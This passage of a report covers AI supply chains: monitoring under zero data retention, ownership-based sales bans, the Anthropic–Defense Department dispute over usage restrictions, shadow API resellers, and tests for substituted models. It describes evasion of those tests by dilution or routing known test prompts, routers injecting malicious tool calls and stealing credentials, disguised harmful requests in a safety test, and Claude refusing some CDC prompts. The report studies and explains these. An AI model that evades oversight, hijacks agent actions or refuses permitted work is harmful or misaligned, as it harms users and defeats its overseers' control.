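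1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If an attacker sends 300 requests, a filter that checks each one separately might stop 297 and miss the three that matter. A reviewer with the whole series could see what the attacker was doing. Anthropic cites this kind of attack, along with espionage and extortion campaigns spread over many requests, as a reason for keeping text.

Zero data retention also moves responsibility to the customer. OpenAI requires customers with such an agreement to make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, but an application company with thousands of users may be much worse at detecting misuse than OpenAI is. OpenAI can withdraw the agreement for particular models and customers, including to investigate severe risks, but it promises to tell the customer in writing first, which would warn a customer that is itself under suspicion.

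In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the text on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see its category and severity but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

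Anthropic has since announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, where automated systems check a rolling window of traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases and letting eligible customers use zero data retention in the meantime. AWS says this arrangement runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock.

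Both systems should work well when an outsider misuses a customer's access, for instance when a thief uses a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to know and can investigate. The systems are weaker when the customer itself is responsible, because its own staff receive the alerts and hold the evidence. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, but it may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without reading what the customer wrote. Misuse spread across several customers could also be harder to detect if each one keeps its own logs.

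### Rules on who may buy

Developers also restrict who may use their models. Anthropic has long refused to sell in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could get around this by buying through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those regions, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic argued that the owners' governments could force such organisations to share data or help intelligence services.

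Enforcing this rule requires finding out who owns the customer, which a location check can't do. An IP address might show that a user is in Shanghai, but a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore will have a Singapore address, and its prompts may look like any other company's.

On Bedrock, Anthropic usually depends on AWS to apply the rule, because AWS holds the account details, payment details and prompts, and Anthropic has none of these. On Foundry, Anthropic handles the text but Microsoft manages the customer's identity, so the two may need to share information to connect a suspicious request with a company's owner. If the customer goes through a router, even the platform may not know which company to investigate.

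A platform's access policy may also differ from the developer's. OpenAI cut off access to its own service from China in July 2024, but Microsoft told reporters at the time that eligible Azure customers there could still use OpenAI's models, which ran in data centres outside China.

The companies around Megaspeed show how hard the ownership test can be to apply. Apex, as an Alibaba subsidiary, would clearly fail it. Megaspeed would pass based on the company register, unless the platform found out who was behind its Singapore owner. Aivres is even harder to assess because Inspur reportedly owns one-third of its parent company, which is below the 50% threshold, but might control the parent in other ways.

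Control is harder to detect when ownership is indirect. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a start-up, multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the start-up, yet it can outvote all other owners at both levels. A platform that only multiplied stakes would miss the control that Anthropic wants to exclude.

### Claude at the Defense Department

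In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) disputed what a developer may forbid when users get its model through other companies.

The department began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, AWS and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to the military, announced that they would offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. Claude would run on AWS inside Palantir's software. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. The dates for Claude Gov and the direct agreement come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

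The partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work, which was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two prohibitions. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once it was in use. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from the department, a partner or the press, much as Microsoft learned from journalists what Unit 8200 kept on Azure.

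Anthropic could still influence a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals would remain wherever the model was deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using a commercial model instead of Claude Gov, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The Defense Department and the cloud companies also tested each new model before approving it for use.

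### What each side wanted to decide

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

The department mainly argued that the military, not its suppliers, decides how to fight within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

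Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude during a war. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a prohibition. An Anthropic executive had also asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in one operation, which Michael took as questioning whether that use was proper.

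Anthropic replied that it was setting conditions on its own product and did not want to approve individual operations. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic denied ever asking for a role in approving the department's decisions. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation the executive asked about. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

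Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model too unreliable, and a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. It defended the surveillance prohibition by arguing that AI can use data about Americans in ways existing law was not written to cover, so a use could be lawful and still unacceptable. The department could answer that it is up to Congress to fix gaps in the law, and Anthropic could reply that no law obliges it to sell a product for every lawful purpose.

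The dispute over exceptions is harder to settle because both descriptions could be accurate. A supplier that grants exceptions by telephone has some say over the operations that need them, even if it never wanted a general right of approval. But Anthropic's say would have depended on the department calling. Anthropic couldn't have stopped the department from ignoring the contract and using Claude anyway.

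### Two courts and two answers

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and cancelled the $200 million agreement.

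Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say a deal was "very close".

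In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it heard the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. It upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. For the majority, the test under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

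Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The two courts focused on different kinds of control. Lin relied heavily on Anthropic's inability to reach a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about what Anthropic could build into a model before delivery. The majority's concern is real, because a developer shapes what its model will refuse. But Anthropic had stated its two prohibitions openly, and the department could test each model and reject it. The government's case would be stronger with evidence that Anthropic had hidden a restriction or planned to, but Lin found none.

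On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request, arguing that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Department of War disliked could get them excluded (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

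For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. They can still use it for other customers, and other federal agencies can buy it. The department may still need Anthropic's models. Lin cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

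### Models that anyone can host

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the control that Anthropic and the department fought over. Anyone with suitable machines can download an open-weight model and run it or sell access to it. The developer doesn't see the prompts and can't suspend a user.

Bedrock offers both proprietary and open-weight models from OpenAI. AWS stores flagged traffic from the proprietary models for up to 30 days, but exempts the open-weight ones, such as gpt-oss-120b. AWS can still suspend a Bedrock customer who misuses gpt-oss-120b, but the customer can then go to another host, or rent a machine and run its own copy. If it runs its own copy, there may be no company screening its prompts.

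The developer can put conditions in the licence, but to enforce them it has to find out about a breach and identify the person responsible. Before release, it can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can often remove those refusals with further training. A rule against Chinese-owned customers would be even harder to enforce, since a download doesn't require an account.

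Claude Gov resembled an open-weight model in that Anthropic couldn't see or stop what its users did. But only a few organisations had access to the weights, and Anthropic knew which ones and could refuse to supply them with the next model. The developer of an open-weight model can keep its next model private, but it can't publish the weights and still withhold them from one customer it distrusts.

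Some customers have good reason to choose an open-weight model. A military can keep using its copy after a dispute with the developer, and a bank can store its documents on its own machines.

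## Unauthorised resale of model access and substituted models

Authorised sellers of proprietary models turn some customers away. OpenAI's service isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Many excluded customers buy from unauthorised resellers instead, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

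*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) defines a "shadow API" as a reseller that offers indirect access to a proprietary model, bypasses the developer's regional limits, sells access through its own accounts and doesn't document where it sends requests. Microsoft's resale of OpenAI's models doesn't fit this definition, because Microsoft documents the arrangement. OpenRouter doesn't fit it either, because it discloses which companies receive the requests.

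Unlike an authorised seller, a shadow API can look to the developer like several ordinary customers, so the developer may not know that anyone is reselling its model. The buyer also knows less than on an authorised platform, because it can't see which model the reseller calls.

### Why people buy from shadow APIs

Some buyers live in an excluded region, while others can't afford the official price or can't pay in a form the developer accepts. In August 2026 Okta, an American company that sells login and identity software, reported resale discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. Many resellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, which also attracts customers who don't want the developer to know who they are.

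These customers are not anonymous to the reseller, which must handle their prompts to forward them. Okta warns that a reseller could leak or sell the prompts. It could also advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one. Selling prompts and substituting models help to explain how a reseller can afford large discounts, as does its use of accounts in breach of the developers' terms.

Most of the resellers researchers have examined are small. Two that Okta looked at had fewer than 1,000 users each, though Okta thinks the Chinese-language trade is much larger. Of the 17 shadow APIs Zhang and colleagues found, 15 belonged to individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four had closed before the researchers finished writing. Setting up such a service takes little programming. Eleven of the 17 ran on free software that combines many model accounts behind a single connection, mainly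 One API and its offshoot New API. Users have downloaded New API about 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Companies can also use this software lawfully to manage their own accounts.

### An audit of three shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the published code of academic papers. They began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses and repeated the search until they found no new ones. This led them to 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The method finds services that academics use, so the 17 services may not be typical of the whole market.

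The researchers chose three popular services for a closer audit between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent the same questions to each endpoint and to the official API of that model's developer.

The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API, but about 37% through each of the three services. On competition mathematics, two models designed for step-by-step reasoning scored about 40 percentage points lower through one service than through the official API. Many other results were close to the official ones.

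Zhang and colleagues also used LLMmap, a fingerprint test that compares the style and content of a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 commercial endpoints failed, meaning their answers most resembled a model other than the one on sale. To check the test, the researchers ran it on six endpoints they had set up, three with the stated model and three with a substitute. It wrongly flagged endpoints with the stated model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. If all 24 commercial endpoints had served the stated model, a 3% error rate would have produced about one failure, so chance is a poor explanation for 11.

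A failed fingerprint is evidence that an endpoint behaves differently from the official model, but it doesn't prove which model was running, because the test can only identify the nearest match in its library. The GPT-5 endpoints at two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics test, which would be surprising for such a small model. In four of the 11 failures, the nearest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that swap.

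A failure also does not prove that the reseller meant to cheat. The reseller may have bought access from another reseller that changed the model without telling it. The longer the chain of resellers, the harder it is for the buyer to find out who made the change.

Passing the fingerprint test can be just as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, even when its medical score fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but reduced the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money. They couldn't confirm this from outside the services.

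These differences matter for safety research too. In one test, researchers disguised harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, then scored its answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who used one of those services would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

### How to test which model is answering

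A buyer can test a seller's claim by comparing its replies with those from a trusted reference, such as the developer's own API or a copy of an open-weight model. A single reply won't settle the question, because language models choose their words partly at random. The buyer has to find out whether two collections of replies differ by more than chance allows. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this:

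1. Send the same prompts many times to the reference and to the suspect, with the same settings.
2. For each prompt, compare the replies in pairs. Score each pair by counting the positions at which the two replies have the same character or token.
3. Calculate the difference *D* between the two collections.
4. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups and calculate *D* again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
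5. Find the share of shuffles that produce a *D* at least as large as the real one. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, reject the claim that the two sources give the same distribution of replies.

The statistic is an estimate of the "maximum mean discrepancy":

*D* = average similarity within the reference replies + average similarity within the suspect replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

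If both sources run the same model in the same way, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source, and *D* should be close to zero.

For example, suppose a buyer asks each source ten times to call a coin toss. Language models are bad at being random, so a model may strongly favour one answer. The reference replies "heads" nine times and "tails" once, while the suspect replies "heads" twice and "tails" eight times. A pair scores 1 if the replies match and 0 if they don't. Within the reference, 36 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 0.80. Within the suspect, 29 of 45 match, or 0.64. Between the two, only 26 of 100 match, or 0.26. So:

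*D* = 0.80 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.92

Only about 0.5% of random shuffles would give a value that large, so the buyer can reject the seller's claim.

Real tests use longer replies and more prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten replies to each, and had a median success rate of 77% at detecting a range of deliberate changes to models. Each of their audits of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

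Later researchers have looked for more revealing questions. *KBF* (2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right. In a trial, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on commercial reseller platforms. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses replies as short as the coin toss above, because a model's biases when asked for a random choice can help identify it.

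All these tests need a trustworthy reference. A buyer in Beijing can produce one for an open-weight model by running the model itself, but it can't lawfully get reference answers from Claude, which is why it went to a reseller.

### Why lawful hosts fail the same tests

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints from nine companies that lawfully offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven failed, including some on Amazon Bedrock. Some endpoints differed from Meta's published weights as much as a different model would.

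A host can run the right model and still change its replies. It may quantise the weights, storing each number less precisely to save memory and computing power. It may add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as AI-generated. It may also make a mistake in the software that selects each token. The buyer may reasonably object if a change makes the model worse, but the host is still not selling a different model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any such change.

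*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model from honest hosts that use different settings. The paper notes that honest hosts also choose different default instructions, penalties for repeating words, and temperatures, which control how random the replies are. These choices usually shift all of a host's replies in a similar way. If a host secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, most replies stay normal and a few look out of place.

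The test therefore runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each reply would be under it. It adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still very improbable. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings. When the researchers recalibrated adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao's, to accept the same range of honest settings, those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main trials.

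The new test has limits too. In one setting, it never detected a 10% substitution by an older release of the same model. It also needs the model's weights, which aren't public for Claude or GPT, so it can't check resellers of those models.

### How a dishonest seller can pass

The easiest way to avoid detection is to substitute only some of the replies, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls "dilution". In the coin example, if the seller sends only one request in five to the substitute, the buyer should expect seven or eight "heads" in ten, compared with nine from the reference. Chance produces a gap like that more often than not. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the same weakness in Gao's test, which did no better than chance when a seller replaced 20% of replies with those of a quantised model.

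A seller that recognises a well-known test question can send it to the real model and send all other requests to a cheaper one. Asking the model its name is even less reliable than using test questions, because the seller can instruct it to give a false name.

Cai and colleagues see hardware as the most robust alternative. The host would use confidential computing, and the chip's signed attestation would show the buyer which software and weights were running. The buyer would then rely on the chip maker's honesty and competence instead of the host's. The slowdown seems modest. In a trial with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3%.

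The host has to agree to all this, and somebody has to publish the measurements the buyer will check. The host's signature protects against a reseller changing the answer only if the signature covers the answer itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes putting the router inside protected hardware too. That could help an honest router operator win customers, but shadow API operators who depend on hiding their suppliers are unlikely to adopt it.

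### Routers that change the answer

A dishonest router can do more harm when the customer uses an AI agent, a program that lets a model act as well as write. The model sends back a "tool call", such as an instruction to install software, and the agent carries it out on the customer's computer. A router that alters the tool call can therefore run its own code on that computer.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code. The researchers also planted login credentials for Amazon's cloud in their traffic, and 17 routers used or tried them. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could miss the attack.

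An honest router can also pass traffic to a dishonest or poorly secured one. Liu and colleagues set up insecure decoys, which handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials. They found 401 sessions in which an agent was already running in fully autonomous mode.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses. However, they sent single, harmless requests with no credentials to steal, so their result is compatible with Liu's. They also found other irregularities. Four services returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled them. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same request, and account records at one of these five showed that customers paid for the excess. That service may have added hidden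 instructions to the prompt or inflated the count.

Wu and colleagues also compared the services' answers to factual questions with the official models' answers. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The worst service answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and lost accuracy in their 24 endpoints. A low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, but customers who pay the official price or more may also get a substituted model.

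Results can also change quickly. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, 7 gained or lost a flag. The services may have changed suppliers, or the test may be unstable near its threshold.

### How pooled accounts hide the user

A developer that receives a request through a router may know only the router as its customer. Many resellers also keep a pool of accounts and choose one for each request.

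A reseller can hide a customer better with a pool of accounts than with a single account. One customer's requests can go through hundreds of accounts, and each account can carry requests from many customers. A developer that examines one account may see a confusing but harmless mixture of questions. To recognise a large customer, it has to find a pattern across accounts whose registered owners seem unconnected. Closing one account barely affects that customer, because the reseller can send the next request through another.

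Resellers are useful for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A laboratory that wants millions of answers from Claude for that purpose therefore has good reason to hide its identity.

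In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation attacks that generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers that spread traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

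According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and Google cited an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which rented much of Megaspeed's computing power, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

The US government supported the developers in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The agencies said these six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used cloud platforms, model aggregators, the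 developers' own APIs and unauthorised resellers known as "transfer stations".

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". China's foreign ministry said that the country's progress reflected its own scientific strength, and told the US not to make "unfounded accusations". The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

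Neither reply addresses the specific claims, but the advisory has weaknesses too. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions, and the list is at best imprecise. The developers' accusations give more detail about how the traffic moved, but the developers compete with the companies they accuse.

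Resellers also make it harder to identify who distilled a model. A reseller can keep its ordinary customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Okta cites reporting by the newsletter ChinaTalk that prompts are an important source of extra income for Chinese resellers. The buyer of this data never sends a request to Claude. The developer can't detect the buyer by looking for a laboratory's pattern of use, because the requests came from real programmers and students.

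### What developers can do about it

The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring for unusual use, such as accounts that are active 24 hours a day. They also want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to share what they know. Anthropic can't read the text that customers send through Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, so it may see only part of a campaign that also uses Bedrock. Okta suggests replacing permanent credentials, which are easy to copy and resell, with ones that soon expire. Okta sells products that do this, but its reasoning applies equally to other suppliers' products.

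Developers may also give suspected distillers worse answers. Without telling the customer, they can vary the answers, limit the reasoning they show, or send the requests to a less capable model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). This makes the answers less useful for training and, unlike closing an account, doesn't alert the distiller.

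However, a student's question may go through the same pooled account as a laboratory's requests, and the student would then get the worse answer too. If the student ran a test like Gao's, it could show that the answers didn't match the official model. The student would probably blame the reseller, even if the reseller had faithfully forwarded every request and the developer had made the substitution.

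## What each layer adds to the price

Shadow APIs attract customers by undercutting the official price. A lawful reseller usually has to charge more than it paid, because it needs to cover its own costs and make a profit. The markup depends on its competitors, how it pays its supplier and whether chips are scarce.

### Markups on markups

A markup is the percentage that a seller adds to its own cost. If three companies in a row each add one, the user pays:

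price = original cost × (1 + m1) × (1 + m2) × (1 + m3)

If the original cost is $100 and three companies each add 20%, the price rises to $120, then $144, then $172.80. The total increase is about 73% rather than 60%, because each later company also marks up the earlier markups. An extra dollar of original cost therefore adds $1.73 to the final price. If each company added a flat $20 instead, the user would pay $160, and an extra dollar of original cost would add only a dollar to the final price.

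Company accounts usually give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what the company sold. A 20% markup is a gross margin of about 17%. The two measures are further apart for very profitable companies. A seller with a 75% gross margin charges four times its direct costs, a markup of 300%.

This arithmetic takes the markups as given. It doesn't explain why a company would choose 20%, or whether it would still do so if another company joined the chain.

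### Monopolists in a row

In 1950 the economist Joseph Spengler analysed chains in which each company is the only seller at its stage, a problem now known as successive monopoly. Each company raises its price to increase its own profit and ignores the sales the others lose as a result.

Suppose users will buy *Q* units at a price of *P* = *a* − *bQ*, and each unit costs *c* to make. A single monopolist makes a profit of (*a* − *bQ* − *c*) × *Q*, which is largest when it sells (*a* − *c*)/2*b* units. The price is then halfway between *c* and *a*.

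Now add a second monopolist, which buys each unit from the first at a wholesale price *w*. By the same reasoning, it sells (*a* − *w*)/2*b* units. To sell *Q* units, the first company therefore has to set *w* = *a* − 2*bQ*, a demand line twice as steep as the users' own. Its best choice is to sell half as many units as before. Each further monopolist halves the quantity again, so with *n* of them:

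*P* = *a* − (*a* − *c*)/2^*n*

*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(2^*n* × *b*)

These are the results when *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2:

| Monopolists in a row | Price to the user | Units sold | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The sellers lose too. Two monopolists earn 12 between them, but if they merged they could cut the price from 8 to 6 and earn 16. Spengler concluded that a merger between a supplier and its customer can benefit the public.

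The formula assumes that demand is a straight line, that each company charges one price per unit, and that its buyer accepts that price without bargaining. It also assumes that the companies after the first have no costs of their own and that the first can make as many units as anyone orders.

That last assumption doesn't fit a shortage of AI chips. If only one unit exists, its price is 9 whether the chain has one monopolist or three, because somebody will pay that much for it. In a severe shortage, extra layers mostly change who gets the profit.

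Even without a shortage, ordinary business arrangements can remove the second markup:

- If several resellers offer the same thing, competition keeps each one's price close to its cost. The user pays about 6, as with one monopolist.
- A supplier can sell a reseller four units as a package. The reseller has then already paid for them, and earns most by selling all four at 6.
- A supplier can charge a fixed fee and sell each unit at cost. The reseller pays 2 a unit and chooses a price of 6, and the fee determines how the two companies divide the profit of 16.

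CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts resemble the package, and Anthropic has made similar promises on a much larger scale. It must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the machines idle, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). While Anthropic has spare capacity under such a contract, answering one more request costs it very little, so the cloud company's markup gives Anthropic little reason to raise its own price.

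### What chip makers and cloud companies keep

NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). For every $100 of sales, NVIDIA spent about $25 on making the products, including the profits of suppliers such as TSMC. It reported a similar margin for the previous quarter, when about $66 of every $100 remained after research and other operating expenses were also subtracted.

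Neoclouds keep far less. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* estimates how the rent from one NVIDIA B200 chip is divided over five years if the owner has no debt. Out of every $100, about $35 pays for running the machine, $3 for overheads, and $54 for depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the machine's working life. That leaves an operating profit of $8. If rents fall slightly, or customers use less than 80% of the capacity, the owner makes almost no return.

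CoreWeave's accounts look similar before interest. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and an operating profit of $207 million, or 6%. Its net interest expense was $846 million, about 23% of revenue and four times its operating profit, and it lost $709 million overall.

In the example with two monopolists, the second buys at 6 and sells at 8, so it keeps a quarter of the price. CoreWeave kept only 6% before interest, which suggests a chain where one company has great power over prices and the next has little. But CoreWeave is growing very fast and may earn more once it has filled its new data centres.

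### The same chip at different rents

According to McKinsey, neoclouds charge "as much as 85 percent less" than hyperscalers for GPUs. That figure is a maximum, so the usual gap may be much smaller. Some of the gap covers the cost of the much larger set of software and services that hyperscalers run around the chips.

Rents for the same chip have also changed a lot over time. The list price of an H100 fell from $3.00 an hour in 2023 to $2.00 in 2025, according to McKinsey. Rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose 36%, from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 a year later, according to an index by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in measuredai's *Neoclouds* (2026). In November 2026 CoreWeave said that rents for its older chips had risen another 30% to 50% in one quarter, as Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reported.

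Newer chips followed the same course. McKinsey expected the B200's price to halve over five years, from $4.40 an hour to $2.20. But in August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company's prices for the newest chips were "setting new highs", according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). All these figures predate the US rule of 19 November 2026 on renting to Chinese companies, which may have lowered rental prices.

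A customer that rented directly from CoreWeave throughout this period had the same number of companies above it in the supply chain in 2026 as in 2025. Scarcity can therefore change the price by more than a typical reseller's markup.

### Fees for selling someone else's model

Routers charge some of the lowest fees in the chain. OpenRouter passes on the host's price without a markup and charges a 5.5% fee when a customer buys credits. The minimum fee is $0.80, which is 16% of a $5 purchase. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency pay a 5% fee.

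Model platforms take much more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill customers for Claude, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through cloud companies and paid them roughly $351 million, or about 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

The fee seems to have doubled since then. Cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times reported that fees to "channel partners" rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Dividing that increase by the cloud revenue gives an estimate of about 35 cents per dollar, which is imprecise because the partners include some companies other than the three clouds.

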